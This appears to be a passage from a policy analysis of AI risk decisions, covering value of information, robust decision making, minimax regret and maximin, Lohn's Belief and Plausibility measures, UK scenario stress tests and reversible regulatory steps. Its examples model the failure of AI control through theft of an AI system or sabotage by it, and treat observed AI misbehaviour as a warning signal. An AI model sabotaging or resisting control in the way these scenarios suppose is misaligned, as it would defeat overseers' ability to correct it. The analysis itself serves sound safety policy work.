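Suppose the regulator in the small example can learn leakage, L, exactly before deciding whether to triple M at a cost of 10. Tripling M is worth the cost only if L is between about 0.47 and 6.3, because outside that range the extra monitoring makes too little difference. L has a 15% chance of being below the range and a 13% chance of being above it, so there is a 28% chance that the regulator would change its mind and not triple M. In those cases, changing its mind leaves it better off by 7.1 units on average. Learning L is therefore worth 0.28 × 7.1, or 2.0 units, and raises the expected gain from 21.9 to 23.9.

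Learning the value of growth, G, is worth almost nothing to the regulator, who would change its decision only if G were above 7.8 or below 0.14. This happens in fewer than one draw in 10,000. Learning the starting value of monitoring, M, is worth even less. Yet the total-effect indices for failure are 35% for growth and 21% for monitoring, so an analyst who relied on them might fund research on both.

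The value of information changes with the cost of the lever, while the variance shares stay the same.

| Cost of tripling M | Net gain of tripling now | Value of learning L | Value of learning G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 2 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| 50 | −18 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Information about leakage is worth most when tripling M costs 30, the point at which tripling is only just worthwhile on present knowledge. At a cost of 50, the regulator would leave monitoring unchanged unless it learned that L was in the range where tripling helps most. An analyst therefore needs to know the options and their costs to tell whether a large driver is worth studying.

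Facts can also be worth more together than separately. At a cost of 10, learning both L and G is worth 4.1 units, about twice as much as learning L alone, even though learning G alone is worth nothing. Once the regulator knows L, its decision may be close enough for G to change it. Learning all three parameters is worth 6.8 units, the most that any research on this model could be worth to this regulator.

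Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, tested the measure on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected benefit of 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had varied one or two parameters at a time and concluded that the choice was sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen assigned a distribution to each uncertain parameter and found that knowing any one of those five exactly would add less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable parameter to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original tests, as Felli and Hazen list them, did not vary. Knowing all the parameters would add about 6 weeks.

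The original analysts had asked how easily the best choice could change. Felli and Hazen also asked how much would be lost by choosing wrongly, which is often little when two options are nearly equal. They had to infer their distributions from the ranges and comments in the original article, so the exact figures in weeks depend on their reading of it. Still, the case shows that a list of sensitive parameters can include several that hardly matter to the decision and omit the one that matters most.

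Research also takes money and time. *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* says that more research is unjustified if its expected value doesn't exceed its cost. If tripling M costs 10 units, a study of leakage that costs 3 would be unjustified even if it removed all uncertainty about leakage. Real studies leave some uncertainty, so they are worth less than the formula gives.

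The calculation also takes many runs. *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) describes it as two nested expectations. For each value of L, the analyst averages each option's result over the other parameters and picks the best option, then averages those best results over L. With two options, 1,000 values of L and 1,000 draws of the other parameters for each value, this takes 2 million runs. Using too few of these inner draws tends to overstate the value of information, because the option that looks best in a small sample often does so only by chance.

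### Choosing when the priors are in dispute

Both the net gain and the value of information depend on the priors. The second modeller, who is surer about leakage and less sure about growth, would value learning L at almost nothing and learning G at about 1.2 units. But that modeller would also expect a net gain from tripling M, of 31 units, so the regulator can act without deciding which modeller is right.

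Other disputes do affect the choice. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call a situation deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. Disputes about advanced AI usually involve all three. They propose robust decision making, which means looking for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and value systems, even if it isn't the best in any of them. RAND's recommendation to list goals, uncertainties and choices separately comes from this approach.

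Analysts and decision-makers go through the following steps, usually several times:

1. They list the levers, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them.
2. A computer runs each candidate strategy in hundreds to millions of plausible futures.
3. The analysts search for the futures in which a promising strategy does badly, for which scenario discovery is one tool.
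4. They change the strategy to deal with those futures, or add a new strategy, and test again.
5. They describe the futures in which the final strategy still fails, so that decision-makers know what they are betting on.

Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out a possible one, because analysts can examine a strange future later if the choice turns out to depend on it. They applied the method to global sustainable development, which, like advanced AI, spans decades and divides experts. No fixed policy did well everywhere. The most promising policy set environmental milestones ten years ahead and was adjusted each year to reach them, provided the cost stayed within limits. They then asked other colleagues to imagine surprises and tested the policy against those too. The study was a demonstration and didn't recommend an actual policy.

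The method still uses probabilities, mainly near the end, when only a few uncertainties affect the choice. Lempert and colleagues then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, which is a threshold analysis of the probabilities.

### Regret and good enough

Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same setting. Suppose again that control can fail through theft of an AI system or sabotage by it. A pessimist puts the probability of theft at 50% and of sabotage at 40%, while an optimist puts them at 10% and 30%. The budget can pay to halve one of the two risks, and both levers cost the same.

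| Lever | Risk of failure, pessimist's priors | Risk of failure, optimist's priors | Regret, pessimist's priors | Regret, optimist's priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve theft | 55% | 33.5% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Halve sabotage | 60% | 23.5% | 5 points | 0 points |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks halving sabotage, which is at most 5 points worse than the alternative. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is halving theft, because its risk never exceeds 55%.

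Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough in as many settings as possible. If the policymaker accepts any risk below 58%, halving theft is good enough under both sets of priors, while halving sabotage is good enough under only one. If the limit is 30%, halving sabotage is good enough under the optimist's priors, and halving theft isn't good enough under either set. Satisficing works better when the decision has a real limit, such as a legal standard, than when the analyst has to invent one.

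The rules can also lead to opposite choices for the same ensemble. In the small example, tripling M saves 90 units after costs in the 32% of runs where it prevents failure and wastes 10 in the others. The regret of tripling is never more than 10, while the regret of doing nothing can be 90, so the regulator should triple M under minimax regret. But in the worst runs, control fails with or without the extra monitoring. The harm is then 100 if the regulator does nothing and 110 if it triples M, so it should do nothing under maximin. Maximin is a poor rule for comparing levers against catastrophe because this problem arises in any model where some futures end in catastrophe whatever anyone does.

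In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) measured how often such rules disagree in real planning problems. They used existing sets of options for supplying water to Adelaide in Australia, operating Lake Como in Italy and protecting a Dutch-style river delta from floods. For each pair of options, they checked whether two rules ranked the same option higher.

| Rules compared | Adelaide, water supply | Lake Como, flooding | Lake Como, irrigation |
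|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% |
| Average over all scenarios and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Maximin and maximax (best case) | 49% | 49% | 68% |

Maximin and minimax regret agree on less than half of the pairs for Adelaide because many of the options there never meet demand in the worst scenario. Maximin ranks all of those options as equal, much as it ranks all policies as equal when a run ends in catastrophe under every one of them. The results also show that simple averaging and minimax regret almost always agree. McPhail and colleagues note that if one option is better than another in every scenario, the choice of rule can't reverse their order. An analyst can therefore first remove any option that another option beats in every scenario, and argue about the rule only if more than one option is left.

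### Can a decision do without probabilities?

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability describes AI risk poorly. Probability works well for randomness, but experts' uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who judges only by the sides they have seen would put the probability at 1/3, while someone who gives each unseen side an even chance of having a star would put it at 5/12. They have the same evidence but make different assumptions about the unseen sides.

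For AI risk, Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N).

A 25% probability could come from an expert with C = 25% and N = 75%, who claims to know everything relevant, or from one with C = 0.1% and N = 0.3%, who claims to know almost nothing. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have a Belief of 0.05% and disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. Nobody asked the groups whether this was the case, so it is only a possibility, but if true, it would change what a funder should study.

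Combining experts' judgments is difficult with this method. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and gets very different results depending on what their remaining confidence represents and which rule is used to combine their judgments.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
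| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the evidence on which experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but it isn't if they have read the same papers. Lohn admits that having several techniques that give strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable.

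A more basic objection is that every choice implies odds. Felli and Hazen hold that "all uncertainty should be quantified by probability distributions". A regulator might refuse to do this, but it still has to act or not. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and would prevent a catastrophe that does 100 units of harm. If Belief is 6% and Plausibility is 76%, these figures don't settle whether to pay. If the regulator pays, it acts as though the probability were at least 10%, and if it doesn't, at most 10%.

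Halving theft leaves risk 5 points lower than halving sabotage if the pessimist is right and 10 points higher if the optimist is right, so it has the lower expected risk only if the pessimist has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Someone who follows minimax regret and halves sabotage is therefore acting as if that chance is below two-thirds.

Suppose there is also a third option, a temporary halt in AI deployment, which is as bad as a 45% risk of failure under either set of priors once its drawbacks are counted. The largest regret becomes 10 points for halving theft, 15 for halving sabotage and 21.5 for the halt. Minimax regret now selects halving theft, although the new option provides no information about theft or sabotage. The implied odds have moved from one side of two-thirds to the other for no good reason, which is a serious objection to using the rule without checking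 the odds.

The reply about odds doesn't undermine Lohn's main recommendation, which is that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can't replace a probability in the decision, but they help show whether research could change that probability much. An estimate of 25% from someone who knows almost nothing may change a lot after one good study.

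High Plausibility is not a reason for more aggressive policy, although Lohn also suggests it could be one. Plausibility is high for any outcome that people know little about, including an aggressive policy backfiring. A fair comparison would need the Plausibility of harm under each option, which would often be close to 100% for all of them. It is more useful to work out the odds at which the best choice changes and ask whether the people involved can agree on whether the true odds are higher or lower. Lempert and colleagues' question about changing the conclusion leads to the same test.

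### A stress test with five scenarios

Governments often work with far fewer futures than an ensemble contains. Aldane (2026) reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the Government Office for Science developed its five scenarios to explore plausible AI futures in a structured way and to support "more robust" policy.

In a stress test, officials take a proposed policy and ask how it would perform in each scenario. This is a form of satisficing, and it can reveal that a policy relies on an assumption nobody had noticed, such as slow progress or friendly relations between states. Ministers and officials can also discuss five scenarios in detail, which is impossible with 5,000 runs.

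But a policy that passes in four scenarios out of five doesn't have an 80% chance of success, because the scenarios aren't random draws from the possible futures. Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. That is a good reason not to tune a policy to five scenarios, but the test is still useful, because a failure in one plausible scenario is informative however many others there are. Passing all five doesn't rule out failure elsewhere, so an ensemble could then search for futures between or beyond the five in which the policy fails.

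A stress test also needs to compare policies. If every option fails in the scenario with the fastest progress, that is no reason to reject any one of them. Recording each option's regret in each scenario would show officials where the choice of policy matters.

### Steps that the regulator can undo

A regulator can start with a reversible step and decide in advance what would make it change course, instead of settling the dispute about priors or choosing a rule that avoids it. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in ways to adapt. Their example is a climate policy that makes sure emissions fall but has a safety valve that relaxes it if the cost gets too high.

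The small example shows when this is better than waiting for more research. Suppose a free study will reveal leakage, and the regulator can triple M now for 10 units or wait for the result.

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Triple M now, with no refund | 21.9 |
| Wait for the study, with no harm from the delay | 23.9 |
| Wait for the study, with a tenth of the benefit lost to the delay | 20.8 |
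| Triple M now, and recover 6 units by cancelling after the study if that is better | 22.9 |

Waiting is best if it does no harm. If the delay loses more than about 6% of the benefit of monitoring, acting now is better, even without a refund. The refund makes acting now more attractive, because the regulator gets the protection early and can recover most of the money if leakage turns out to be very low or very high.

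A warning signal has value because it might change a decision. In EleutherAI's ensemble, 60% of runs end well if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, and 29% end well if it is higher. Suppose a lever would prevent half of all failures, and failure again does 100 units of harm. If the lever costs 10 units, the regulator should use it whether or not misbehaviour is higher, so the signal is worth nothing. If it costs 25, the regulator should use it only if misbehaviour is higher, and the signal is worth about 1 unit.

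Checking when AI labour is five times human labour gives a more informative signal, with 79% of runs ending well after a good reading and 22% after a bad one. That signal is worth about 3.3 units if the lever still works as well as before. But the regulator would act later, when uncooperative systems may already be harder to control. If the delay cut the share of failures the lever prevents from half to less than about 46%, it would be better to act on the earlier, weaker signal. Anyone who plans to rely on warning signs therefore has to specify which reading triggers action and show that the action would still work at that point.

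Some steps can't be reversed in practice. A developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model that it has released for anyone to download. Ending a pause in AI development doesn't give a country back the lead it lost to a rival in the meantime. Even a reversible rule may last longer than it should if companies and officials come to depend on it. The calculation of a step's net gain should therefore include how hard it would be to reverse and how likely someone is to reverse it.
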